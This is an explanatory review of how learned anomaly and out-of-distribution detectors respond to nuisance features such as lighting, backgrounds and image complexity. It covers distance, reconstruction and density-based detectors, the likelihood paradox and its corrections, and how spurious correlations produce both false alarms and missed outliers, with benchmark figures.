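# Nuisance features and false alarms in learned anomaly detectors

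## What does a learned anomaly detector measure, and what is a nuisance feature?

Anomaly detection means finding inputs that do not fit the rest of the data, such as a cracked tile on a production line or a fraudulent payment among honest ones. A learned anomaly detector learns the normal pattern from examples, which in most settings are all normal. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) explains that pictures of good parts are easy to collect, while listing every way a part might go wrong is costly and complicated. The paper's main test bed, MVTec AD, has 5,354 images in 15 product categories, and only the test images include defects.

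Learned detectors all follow much the same steps, which *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues) describes. A neural network, often one that has already learned to recognise everyday objects, turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation. Some methods then adjust the network to the normal data. A scoring rule gives each new input an anomaly score, which is high when few normal examples have similar representations. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags any input that scores above it.

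Since no anomalies are available, the threshold must also be set using normal data. A common method is to score normal inputs kept out of training and use a high percentile of those scores as the threshold. *Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) tries the 95th and the 99th. At the 95th, one normal input in twenty will set off the alarm, provided that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, adds a margin for sampling error. With 150 normal images, Deng sets the threshold at the ninth-highest score, which gives at least 95% confidence that no more than 10% of normal images will exceed it. Lower limits require more data, and a 1% limit at the same confidence requires at least 299 normal images.

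An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar an input is compared with the training examples. It does not measure damage or danger, although the operator hopes that unfamiliar inputs will indicate them.

### The main families of detector

The simplest family of detectors stores normal data and measures how far a test input is from it. PatchCore, the method of Roth and colleagues, passes each normal image through a fixed network and produces one vector for each small patch. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports about 200,000 vectors for a typical category of 200 to 300 images. PatchCore therefore stores only a subset, called the memory bank, chosen so that every discarded vector has a close neighbour in it. For a test image, PatchCore finds the distance from each patch to its nearest stored vector and bases the image's score on the largest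 of these distances. One odd patch is therefore enough to flag the whole image, which makes the method suitable for small defects such as a hairline scratch.

Reconstruction detectors learn to reproduce normal images. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. If it is trained only on normal images, it should rebuild defects badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. Teacher–student detectors reproduce another network's output instead of the image. *BUSSARD* (2026), a paper on unusual relationships between objects in a scene, describes a student network that learns to match a pretrained teacher's output on normal data. Their outputs differ on unfamiliar patterns, and the difference is the score.

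Density models estimate how probable each input is under the distribution of normal data and flag improbable inputs. Some fit a multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian) to the representations. Others use a normalizing flow, a network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple one through reversible steps, which lets the model compute the probability of any input exactly.

The last family starts from a classifier that already sorts inputs into known classes, and its task has a separate name: out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, or flagging inputs that belong to none of those classes. Three scores recur in this literature, and Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, compare all three:

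- Maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence in its top class. Low confidence counts as a sign of an outsider.
- The energy score uses the raw class outputs h₁, h₂, … before the classifier turns them into probabilities: E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(hᵢ(x)). High energy is suspicious. If every raw output falls by the same amount, the softmax probabilities stay as they were, but the energy rises, so energy registers a general weakness of response that softmax discards.
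- The Mahalanobis distance uses the representation z instead of the outputs. It fits a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to each class and computes √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)), the distance to a class centre in units of the normal spread in that direction. An input far from every centre is suspicious.

Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Renormaly* that the first two families, though quite different in code, both compare a test image with a normal reference, meaning stored examples or statistics of normal data. That reference comes from one particular camera set-up. Any departure from the reference raises the score, including departures nobody cares about.

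### Which differences count?

*RED PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022), which proposes a way to make detectors disregard a labelled attribute, uses a detector for traffic offences to illustrate the problem. The detector is trained on video of lawful traffic in which all the taxi drivers are women and all the bus drivers are men. If a woman then drives a bus lawfully, a current detector is likely to flag her, because the training data contain women driving and contain buses, but never a woman driving a bus.

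Her driving is a relevant feature because it determines whether the video shows an anomaly for the task. Her sex is a nuisance feature, one that varies between inputs but has no bearing on the answer. Cohen and colleagues express this as a condition on the labels. They describe every input by a nuisance value n and relevant attributes a, b, c and so on, and require that whether the input is an anomaly dep
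 only on the relevant attributes. They call a case like the bus driver a pseudo-anomaly, a normal test input whose combination of nuisance and relevant features was absent from training. Their other examples are less socially sensitive but closer to industrial settings, such as training images that cover only some lighting conditions or camera angles.

However, only the detector's operator knows that sex should be ignored. Nothing in the footage indicates this, and another operator may want to ignore different features. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) gives the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle of it. If the task is to classify scenes, the mismatch between the bed and its surroundings makes the image an anomaly. If the task is to recognise objects, the same mismatch should be ignored, and a system that became less sure of the bed because of the cooker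 in the background would be showing a bias.

In medical imaging too, an unfamiliar stain can reasonably be treated as a nuisance or as an anomaly, depending on what the detector is for. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, look for tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals, and they want the detector to ignore differences in the hospitals' stains and imaging procedures. But Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that users of a medical image classifier may want it to refuse any image that deviates from the training data at all. For those users, an unfamiliar stain is a good reason to raise an alarm.

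One possible rule for settling such cases without asking the operator is to separate changes of meaning from changes of appearance. Yang and colleagues call the first a semantic shift, which brings in new classes, and the second a covariate shift, which alters how inputs look but leaves the classes unchanged. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and now works at night, which is a covariate shift. The rule works well for an animal classifier, where a new species matters but nightfall does not.

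For industrial inspection it fails. Yang and colleagues file inspection under sensory anomaly detection, the detection of covariate shifts, because a scratched tile is still a tile. The scratch changes only its appearance. So does a weaker lamp. The defect and the nuisance fall on the same side of the line, and a detector that ignored every change of appearance would be useless for finding scratches. (Part of the confusion is verbal. Ahmed and Courville call a factor semantic whenever it matters in the given context, and in that sense the scratch is semantic after all. But then one must already know what matters.)

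### Counting the mistakes

A false alarm is a normal input that the detector flags, and a miss is a real anomaly that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. False-alarm rates can mislead when anomalies are rare. If one part in a thousand has a crack, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about fifty good parts for every cracked part inspected.

Most papers avoid choosing a threshold and report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the share of all pairs of one anomaly and one normal input in which the anomaly has the higher score, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

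OOD papers often also report FPR95. FPR stands for false-positive rate, but the term means something different in factory inspection. In an inspection paper such as Deng's, a "positive" is an alarm, so the false-positive rate is the false-alarm rate. In the OOD papers, a "positive" is an input from a known class. Ming and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of known-class inputs, and FPR95 is the share of outsiders it also accepts, which is a miss rate. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) reports that, with the image collection CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the energy score cut average FPR95 by 18 percentage points compared with softmax confidence. This means that the detector caught more outsiders, while its false-alarm rate stayed at the 5% set by the definition of FPR95.

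AUROC can fail to reveal false alarms caused by a nuisance feature. Suppose sound tiles score between 0 and 1, cracked tiles score between 2 and 3, and the threshold is 1.5, so the detector makes no mistakes. If a lamp then dims and adds 2 to every score, sound tiles score between 2 and 3, cracked tiles score between 4 and 5, and the detector flags every tile. The AUROC on the dim images is still 1 because every cracked tile still outscores every sound one. FPR95 would not reveal the problem either if the evaluator reset the threshold on the dim images.

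Mixing the two conditions in the test set lowers the AUROC only slightly, even though the detector flags every sound tile under the dim lamp. Suppose the set has equal numbers of bright and dim images, and scores are spread evenly within each range. The detector then fails only when comparing bright cracked tiles with dim sound ones, whose scores now overlap completely. It ranks these pairs no better than chance, and they make up a quarter of the total, so the AUROC drops to 0.875.

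A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold in use, even when conditions have not changed. On one type of factory image, Deng measured an AUROC of 0.974 across all defect types, but the calibrated threshold caught only 70.7% of the small point defects and raised false alarms on 6.8% of normal images. Over three random splits of the data, the AUROC varied by about 0.006, while the share of point defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. *RankShift* (2026) reports a larger gap on a collection of computer logs, with an AUROC of 0.983 but only 21% of anomalies caught at a false-alarm limit of 5%. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) converts error rates into hourly workload. At ten frames a second, and with a threshold low enough to catch 90% of anomalous frames, surveillance detectors produced a median of about 26,400 false alarms an hour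 on the scenes they were trained on. Their average AUROC on those scenes was only 0.704, but that figure alone does not show that there would be too many false alarms for any staff to handle.

The false-alarm rate of a fixed threshold also drifts in real recordings. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of about 21%, against a target of 10%, when the test recordings of machine noise came from a different session. In *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, Sánchez Andreu (2026) checked thresholds meant to flag 0.1% of normal vibration data. On held-out normal data, the actual rate ranged from 0.05% to 16.6%, depending on the network and the test run. In one run, the AUROC for whole recordings was 0.997, but 2.05% of the short normal windows within them crossed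 the threshold, about twenty times the planned rate.

Better calibration on the old data would not have closed these gaps. The 95% confidence behind Deng's threshold assumes that normal scores keep coming from one fixed distribution, and Deng states that this confidence does not hold when the domain shifts.

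## How does a harmless change turn into an anomaly flag?

Imagine a distance detector whose network describes every part by just two numbers, one for shape and one for brightness. The nearest normal image lies at (0, 0), and the detector flags anything more than 2 away from it. A sound part in dim light has the representation (0.5, 4). A scratched part in nearly normal light has (2.5, 0.5). Their anomaly scores are:

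- sound part in dim light: √(0.5² + 4²) = 4.03
- scratched part: √(2.5² + 0.5²) = 2.55

The detector flags both parts, and an inspector who starts from the top of the list will pick up the sound part first. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold high enough to clear the sound part also clears the scratched one. Without the brightness number, the sound part would score 0.5 and the scratched part 2.5, and the detector would flag only the scratched part.

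The distance is being computed as intended. It adds up squared differences over all the features, so a difference of four units in brightness counts as much as a difference of four units in shape. Measuring each feature in units of its normal spread, as the Mahalanobis distance does, can make the problem worse. A well-run factory keeps its lamps steady, so brightness hardly varies among the training images. If the standard deviation of brightness in those images is 0.1, the dim part's four-unit difference puts it 40 standard deviations from normal.

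Irrelevant features do some harm even when they stay within their usual range. *No Free Lunch* (2023) argues that each attribute added to a representation makes anomalies in the other attributes harder to detect. *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) finds that, in a simplified Gaussian setting, the gap between the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal inputs flagged shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of attributes. The square root arises because, with d independent features of unit variance, the squared distance of a normal input from the centre has a standard deviation of √(2d). A defect that shifts one feature by 3 adds 9 to the squared distance. With two features that is 4.5 standard deviations, which is hard to overlook, but with 200 features it is only 0.45.

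### Familiar values in an unfamiliar combination

A nuisance can also cause a false alarm when its value appears in the training data. For example, a detector might represent each image by car model on one axis and camera angle on the other, and flag any image more than 2 from the nearest training image. If the training images show a saloon only from the front, at (0, 0), and a van only from the side, at (4, 4), then a saloon seen from the side lies at (0, 4). The detector flags it because the nearest training image is 4 away, even though the training data contain both saloons and side views. If the representation left out the angle, the distance would be zero.

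This geometry explains the example of the lawful woman bus driver in the previous section. Cohen and colleagues point out that when a representation holds both relevant and nuisance features, a sparse region is no longer a reliable sign of an anomaly, because unusual combinations of the two fall in sparse regions whether or not they matter.

They measured the effect by removing some pairings from the training data and checking how often an unseen but normal pairing scored as more anomalous than a familiar one. On SmallNORB, a collection of images of toys from known camera angles, a standard pretrained network with nearest-neighbour scoring ranked the unseen pairing higher in 82% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. A version that adapted its network to the normal data did worse, at 87%. On a set of synthetic cars, the same two detectors ranked the unseen pairing higher in only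 56% and 60% of comparisons, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the data. The worst case was a set of shoes shown as photographs or sketches. Slippers were the true anomaly, and sandal photographs and boot sketches were missing from training. The adapted detector ranked these harmless unseen pairings above the slippers in about 61% of comparisons.

A detector cannot treat every new combination of familiar values as harmless, because some are defects, such as a left-hand bracket on a right-hand door.

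### Reconstruction errors that cover the whole image

A dim lamp can also trigger a false alarm in a reconstruction detector, even though this kind of detector doesn't measure distances from stored images. Suppose an autoencoder was trained on images of brightly lit parts. Its short code has room for the features that varied among those images, but overall brightness was not one of them. Given a dim image, the network may therefore rebuild the part at its usual brightness. If a patch of metal has a value of 0.5 in the dim image and 0.8 in the rebuilt one, the error is 0.3, and it is similar across the whole image.

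Whether a dim image raises an alarm depends on how the network behaves outside its training range. A more flexible network might rebuild the image accurately and raise no alarm. But a network that rebuilds anything accurately will also rebuild scratches, so its reconstruction error won't reveal them.

In a teacher–student detector, the residual is the gap between the two networks' outputs for a patch. Cao and colleagues describe how residuals on normal images stay close to a fixed average at each position, while defects push them away from it. New lighting also pushes them away, because the student learned to match the teacher only on images from the old set-up. However, a lighting change moves the residuals at nearly every position, while a scratch moves them only where it lies.

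An image-level score can hide whether a change is local or widespread. Cao and colleagues average the highest 1% of patch scores. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, each with a normal score of 0.1. A scratch raises ten of them to 0.5, while a dim lamp raises all 1,000 to 0.5. The average of the top ten is 0.5 in both cases, so the score alone cannot distinguish a scratch from a change in lighting.

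### Density models and the house-number problem

A density model's anomaly score is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, the probability density the model assigns to the input. If shape and brightness vary independently in normal data, the log-likelihood is log p(shape) + log p(brightness). An improbable brightness lowers this total just as an improbable shape does, so the dim part again sets off an alarm. With models of whole images, however, researchers found that irrelevant features could also raise the likelihood, sometimes enough to give obviously anomalous inputs lower anomaly scores than normal data.

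The idea of rejecting low-density inputs dates back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. By 2018, generative models were good enough to try it on photographs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Unseen CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. This measure is the negative log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, which means the typical house number had a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the typical animal or vehicle.

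A flow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) also gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits (MNIST). Two other kinds of generative model did the same, and averaging five flows did not help. The effect ran in only one direction, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 model gave its highest likelihoods to plain squares of a single colour, at 0.589 bits.

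Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation around them. A bell curve's density is highest at its centre, so data clustered near the centre have a higher average density than samples from the curve itself. They derived this only for a restricted type of flow and with what they call a crude approximation, but they tested its prediction that making an image greyer, which reduces the variation in its pixels, would raise its likelihood. It did so for both collections. On this evidence, a hazy lens could lower the anomaly scores of both sound and cracked parts.

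### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found the same problem with DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a model on short DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria and tested whether it could detect classes that biologists discovered later. The AUROC was only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a crude statistic that ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. For models trained on images of clothing, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels. Black background is easy to predict, and images of digits have more of it than images of clothing.

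Their account splits each input x into a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, which carries the patterns specific to the training data. If the two are independent, then p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S), and a large background term can swamp the other. Nobody has to separate the two parts by hand. Ren and colleagues train a second model, p₀, on copies of the training data in which they have replaced a random 10–20% or so of the pixels or letters. The replacements destroy the specific patterns but leave the general statistics largely intact. The new score is the log-likelihood ratio:

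LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models describe the background equally well, the background terms cancel, and the log-likelihood ratio is approximately log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S). A low ratio then indicates an anomaly.

Suppose the main model gives a shirt image a log-likelihood of −1,100, with −200 from the background and −900 from the garment. It gives a digit image −600, with −100 from the background and −500 from the digit, so the digit wrongly looks more normal. The background model gives the same values for both backgrounds, but it gives the garment −1,300 because it never learned what intact clothes look like. It gives the digit the same −500 as the main model because neither model learned digits. Subtracting the background model's totals from the main model's gives log-likelihood ratios of 400 for the shirt and 0 for the digit, so the shirt now correctly looks more normal.

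The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for detecting digits among clothing images, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for house numbers among CIFAR-10 images. The gain on bacteria was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using separate sets of outsiders, such as greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, but they report that simulated outsiders can be used instead.

### Subtracting the complexity

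A few months later, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the problem to image complexity instead. They took images of random noise, averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and computed the likelihood at each step. The likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler, until the whole image was one colour. They then measured complexity by the size of an image file after lossless compression, for instance as a PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9, so sorting images from smallest to largest file would give roughly the same order as sorting them from highest to lowest likelihood.

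Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension, from the negative log-likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S marks an image as an outsider. S is also a likelihood ratio, since a compressor that needs L bits for an image implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. S is high when the compressor gives an image a higher probability than the trained model does. The compressor serves as a general-purpose model of all images, so no second network is needed. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. The gain was much smaller for CIFAR-100, which contains other kinds of everyday object (0.582 to 0.736). With PixelCNN++, another model, the correction slightly hurt detection of TinyImageNet, a varied set of photographs, lowering the AUROC from 0.642 to 0.589.

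If image complexity drives the raw likelihood, it can cause false alarms as well as misses. A cluttered background will tend to raise a normal part's anomaly score, and a blank background will tend to lower a defective part's score.

### What later work made of these explanations

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause in how flows compute likelihood. Many flows consist of layers that predict some of the pixels from the rest, and an image gets a high likelihood when those predictions are good. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow can predict well without learning anything about what a picture shows. A flow trained on clothing filled in the missing pixels of handwritten digits just as easily. This fits both earlier accounts, since black backgrounds and simple images are full of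 pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. Flows can tell the two collections apart, and did so when Kirichenko and colleagues trained them explicitly for that, but ordinary training does not encourage them to learn the difference.

A more general argument comes from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*. For data from any distribution Q, the average log-likelihood under a model p is

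E[log p(x)] = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

where KL(Q‖p) measures how badly p fits Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, roughly how varied and unpredictable its data are. The first term is what a detector needs. The second has nothing to do with the model, yet it raises the likelihood of low-entropy data such as house numbers. In a ratio of two models the entropy cancels, and the average becomes KL(Q‖p₀) − KL(Q‖p). This explains why ratios help, and also shows their limit. The ratio only compares two misfits, and nothing guarantees that the trained model's misfit will grow faster than the background model's on every kind of outsider.

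Other researchers doubted that high density should count as a sign of normality. In a bell curve with 3,072 dimensions, the density peaks at the centre, but practically all samples lie about 55 standard deviations away from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed checking whether the likelihood is typical of normal data, so that a value can be too high as well as too low. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) developed a broader version of this test and concluded that the earlier failures need not mean that the models had learned the wrong density. Kirichenko and colleagues object that the test cannot catch anomalies whose likelihoods match those of normal data. The test can also cause a new kind of false alarm, because a harmless change that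 makes images plainer can push their likelihoods over the upper limit.

A model can give images of house numbers a high density and yet never generate one because probability is density times volume, and the volume can be tiny. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues give this explanation in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024), using a mixture of two bell curves in three dimensions. The curve for normal data has width σ in two directions and a much smaller width ε in the third, while the curve for outsiders has width σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The model draws a fraction δ of its samples from the outsider curve. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the density at the centre of the outsider curve is about ten times that at the centre of the normal one, even though only one sample in a thousand comes from the outsider curve. Kamkari and colleagues therefore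 accept an input only if its density is high and the data around it vary in enough directions. Their explanation covers diffusion models as well as flows, and *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) confirms that input complexity strongly affects diffusion likelihoods too.

The corrections themselves have held up less well than the diagnosis. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, re-tested both on ten pairs of image collections with a single type of flow. Six of the pairs give the following AUROCs (CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces):

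| Normal data | Outsiders | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.851 | 0.794 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.446 | 0.800 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.972 | 0.881 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.991 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.183 | 0.574 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.087 | 0.341 |

Both corrections fix the case that made the problem famous. But when digits are normal and clothes are the outsiders, raw likelihood works almost perfectly, and both corrections make detection worse than guessing. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) found a similar reversal in another type of model trained on clothing. The complexity score detected pure noise no better than chance (0.490), although raw likelihood had detected all of it. An operator cannot know whether to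 apply the correction without knowing in advance whether the outsiders will be simpler or more complex than the normal data.

Combining likelihood with complexity has also given mixed results. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) fits a model to both jointly and reports that it detected every out-of-distribution dataset in its evaluation. In Kim and Yoon's re-test, the same approach scored only 0.405 at detecting faces among CIFAR-10 images.

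The likelihood ratio doesn't remove the effect of brightness either. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) varied only the brightness of the house numbers. With a background model trained on blurred images, the AUROC was 0.995 at a fifth of the original brightness and 0.312 at 1.8 times the original, although the digits were equally foreign to CIFAR-10 at both settings.

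Much recent work has moved density models from pixels to representations. Kirichenko and colleagues had already found that flows detect out-of-distribution inputs better when they learn from high-level features. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted a diffusion model to the features of a pretrained network to test whether density models detect such inputs poorly because they work on pixels. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) runs such models on several networks and uses the result that indicates the strongest anomaly. This suits an operator who wants to detect every kind of change, but when an operator wants to ignore lighting, the network most sensitive to lighting determines whether a lighting change raises a false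 alarm.

Features from a pretrained network can still carry a lot of information about brightness. In one test, Kim and Yoon used ordinary handwritten digits as the normal data and altered digits as the anomalies. They scored each image only by its similarity to the stored normal images in a pretrained network's features. These scores separated digits with altered brightness from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.983, and digits in artificial fog with an AUROC of 0.9997. The benchmark counts these as successful detections, but a brightened 7 is still a 7, so nearly all of them would be false alarms for anyone who only wants to know whether the image shows a proper digit.

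## Do shortcuts cause false alarms, missed anomalies or both?

Carvalho and colleagues use the example of a bank's payment monitor to show that one shortcut can cause both false alarms and missed anomalies. The bank trains the monitor on honest payments, mostly made during business hours. If the monitor learns to score payments mainly by time of day, it will flag honest customers who pay their bills at night and pass a fraudulent payment made at noon.

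The link between business hours and honest payments is a spurious correlation, an association in the training data that need not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data by using such a correlation. Suppose the monitor rates how unusual the hour and the payee are, each from 0 to 10, and its anomaly score is 0.9 × hour + 0.1 × payee. Rent paid to the usual landlord at 3 a.m. scores 9, while a noon transfer to a fraudster's account scores 1. Any threshold low enough to catch the fraud will also flag the rent.

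Training on normal data alone makes this hard to avoid. Carvalho and colleagues point out that the detector can come to rely on any feature that keeps recurring among the normal examples. If a classifier were trained on both honest and fraudulent payments, its data would include some frauds at noon, and each would count against the rule that noon payments are normal. The monitor's training data contains no frauds, so it has no examples that count against the rule.

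An unfamiliar nuisance value raises the anomaly score, while a familiar one hides anomalies in a way that depends on the detector. In a plain distance detector, a familiar value adds nothing to the score, so the relevant features alone have to push it over the threshold. In a classifier, a familiar background can do more harm because it can increase confidence that the input belongs to a known class.

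### Outsiders on familiar backgrounds

Ming and colleagues measured the second effect. They describe an image as x = τ(z_inv, z_e), where τ turns two sets of features into pixels. z_inv holds the relevant features, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and z_e holds nuisance features, such as water in the background. If a classifier is trained only on waterbirds and landbirds, a picture of a boat on water has an unknown class but a familiar nuisance value. They call this kind of shared-nuisance outlier "spurious OOD". A picture of an indoor cat has both an unknown class and an unfamiliar nuisance value.

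Their main experiment uses Waterbirds, a set of synthetic images that show the two kinds of bird against water or land. They control a correlation r, the share of waterbirds on water and of landbirds on land. At r = 0.5 the background gives no clue to the bird, and at r = 0.9 it gives the right answer nine times out of ten. They trained a standard image classifier at three values of r and scored inputs by energy. The shared-nuisance outliers were photographs of land and water scenes. The other outsiders came from SVHN, the house numbers met earlier, and from iSUN and LSUN, two collections of other scenes. The table gives FPR95 for each:

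| Outsiders | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.89% | 74.22% | 74.39% |
| iSUN | 19.69% | 43.22% | 57.40% |
| LSUN | 22.60% | 43.30% | 52.68% |
| SVHN | 15.32% | 25.53% | 43.89% |

All of these errors are misses, since FPR95 holds the false-alarm rate at 5%.

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks. Its figures have a standard deviation of 12 to 13 percentage points over four training runs, so the rise of 14.5 points is not much larger than the spread between runs. The detector also missed about 60% of the scenes at r = 0.5, when the background could not help the classifier tell the birds apart, so the shortcut cannot be the only reason these outsiders are hard to catch. Misses rose more for the outsiders in the other three rows, by 29 to 38 points.

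The classes that the classifier assigned to the outsiders are better evidence of a shortcut. It labeled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" but only 19.3% of the land scenes, whereas a classifier that ignored backgrounds would give both kinds of scene that label equally often.

Ming and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. They trained a classifier to separate grey hair from other colours, using data in which 82.9% of grey-haired people were men and 82.9% of the others were women. The shared-nuisance outliers were bald men, who share the nuisance feature of being male but have no hair to classify. The detector accepted 71.28% of them, compared with 5.63% to 18.85% of the images in the three unrelated collections. The classifier labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired, though this may be partly due to age, since grey hair and baldness often occur together.

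### Why the shortcut survives training

Ming and colleagues prove that a shortcut can survive training on several environments (groups of data captured under different settings of the nuisance), even when training keeps only a rule that works equally well in all of them. Their simplified setting has two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The relevant features have mean yμ_inv and variance σ_inv², and the nuisance features have mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e differ between environments.

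Suppose there are no more environments than nuisance features, and the means μ_e are linearly independent. Then there is always a direction p, a vector of length 1, for which

pᵀμ_e / σ_e² = β

with the same positive β in every environment. A classifier that gives the nuisance signal pᵀz_e a weight of 2β is therefore using the best weight everywhere, and comparing environments will not expose it.

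If the classes are equally common, an outsider with no relevant signal at all receives the probability

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β pᵀz_e))

With β = 1, a nuisance signal of 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence. If σ_e is also 1, the signal among ordinary members of class 1 has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so about one in ten of them exceeds 2.3. A boat on a typical stretch of water could easily have a signal that strong. The theorem proves only that such outsiders exist, and how common they are depends on the data.

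A shortcut can even be the better rule during training. In the same setting with equally common classes, a classifier that uses only the background has a lower average loss than one that uses only the bird whenever the background separates the classes more cleanly, meaning pᵀμ_e/σ_e > ‖μ_inv‖/σ_inv.

### Does another score catch them?

Ming and colleagues compared five scores on the same kind of classifier. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, softmax confidence accepted 74.68% of the shared-nuisance outliers and 47.53% of the other outliers. The Mahalanobis distance, which is computed on the representation, accepted 69.35% of the shared-nuisance outliers and 0.80% of the others. Even the best score for the shared-nuisance outliers, which compared correlations between features inside the network, accepted 58.25% of them.

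The 0.80% figure deserves some suspicion. The detector catches nearly all outsiders with unfamiliar backgrounds but few with familiar ones, as we would expect if it were largely detecting the background. That sensitivity would also cause false alarms on known birds in new places, but the experiment included none.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested eleven existing detectors on five sets of shared-nuisance outliers. UrbanCars has city and country cars whose background and a nearby object both correlate with the type of car, and its outsiders are the same scenes without the car. In Animals MetaCoCo, the outsiders are two animal species left out of training but shown on the same backgrounds as the rest. Spurious ImageNet consists of photographs that contain only a telltale accompaniment, such as a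 bird feeder with no bird. These are the miss rates, again at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.9% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 83.8% | 74.1% |
| Energy | 89.2% | 98.6% | 95.5% | 84.8% | 76.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 49.2% | 96.0% | 39.0% | 93.0% | 90.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.8% | 94.4% | 42.5% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
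| Zohrabi and colleagues' method | 4.7% | 93.7% | 19.0% | 70.1% | 58.0% |

A detector that compares representations with stored examples nearly solves Waterbirds, the standard test, but no method comes close to solving CelebA. Testing a new remedy only on Waterbirds therefore gives little evidence that it works for other nuisances.

Training helps explain why Waterbirds was so much harder for Ming and colleagues. Zohrabi and colleagues found that adapting a pretrained network to the bird images generally made out-of-distribution images harder to detect, especially for scores that use the network's representation. Raising the correlation between bird type and background from 50% to 90% also hurt most detectors. If a network has never been trained to tell these waterbirds from these landbirds, its training has not rewarded relying on the water.

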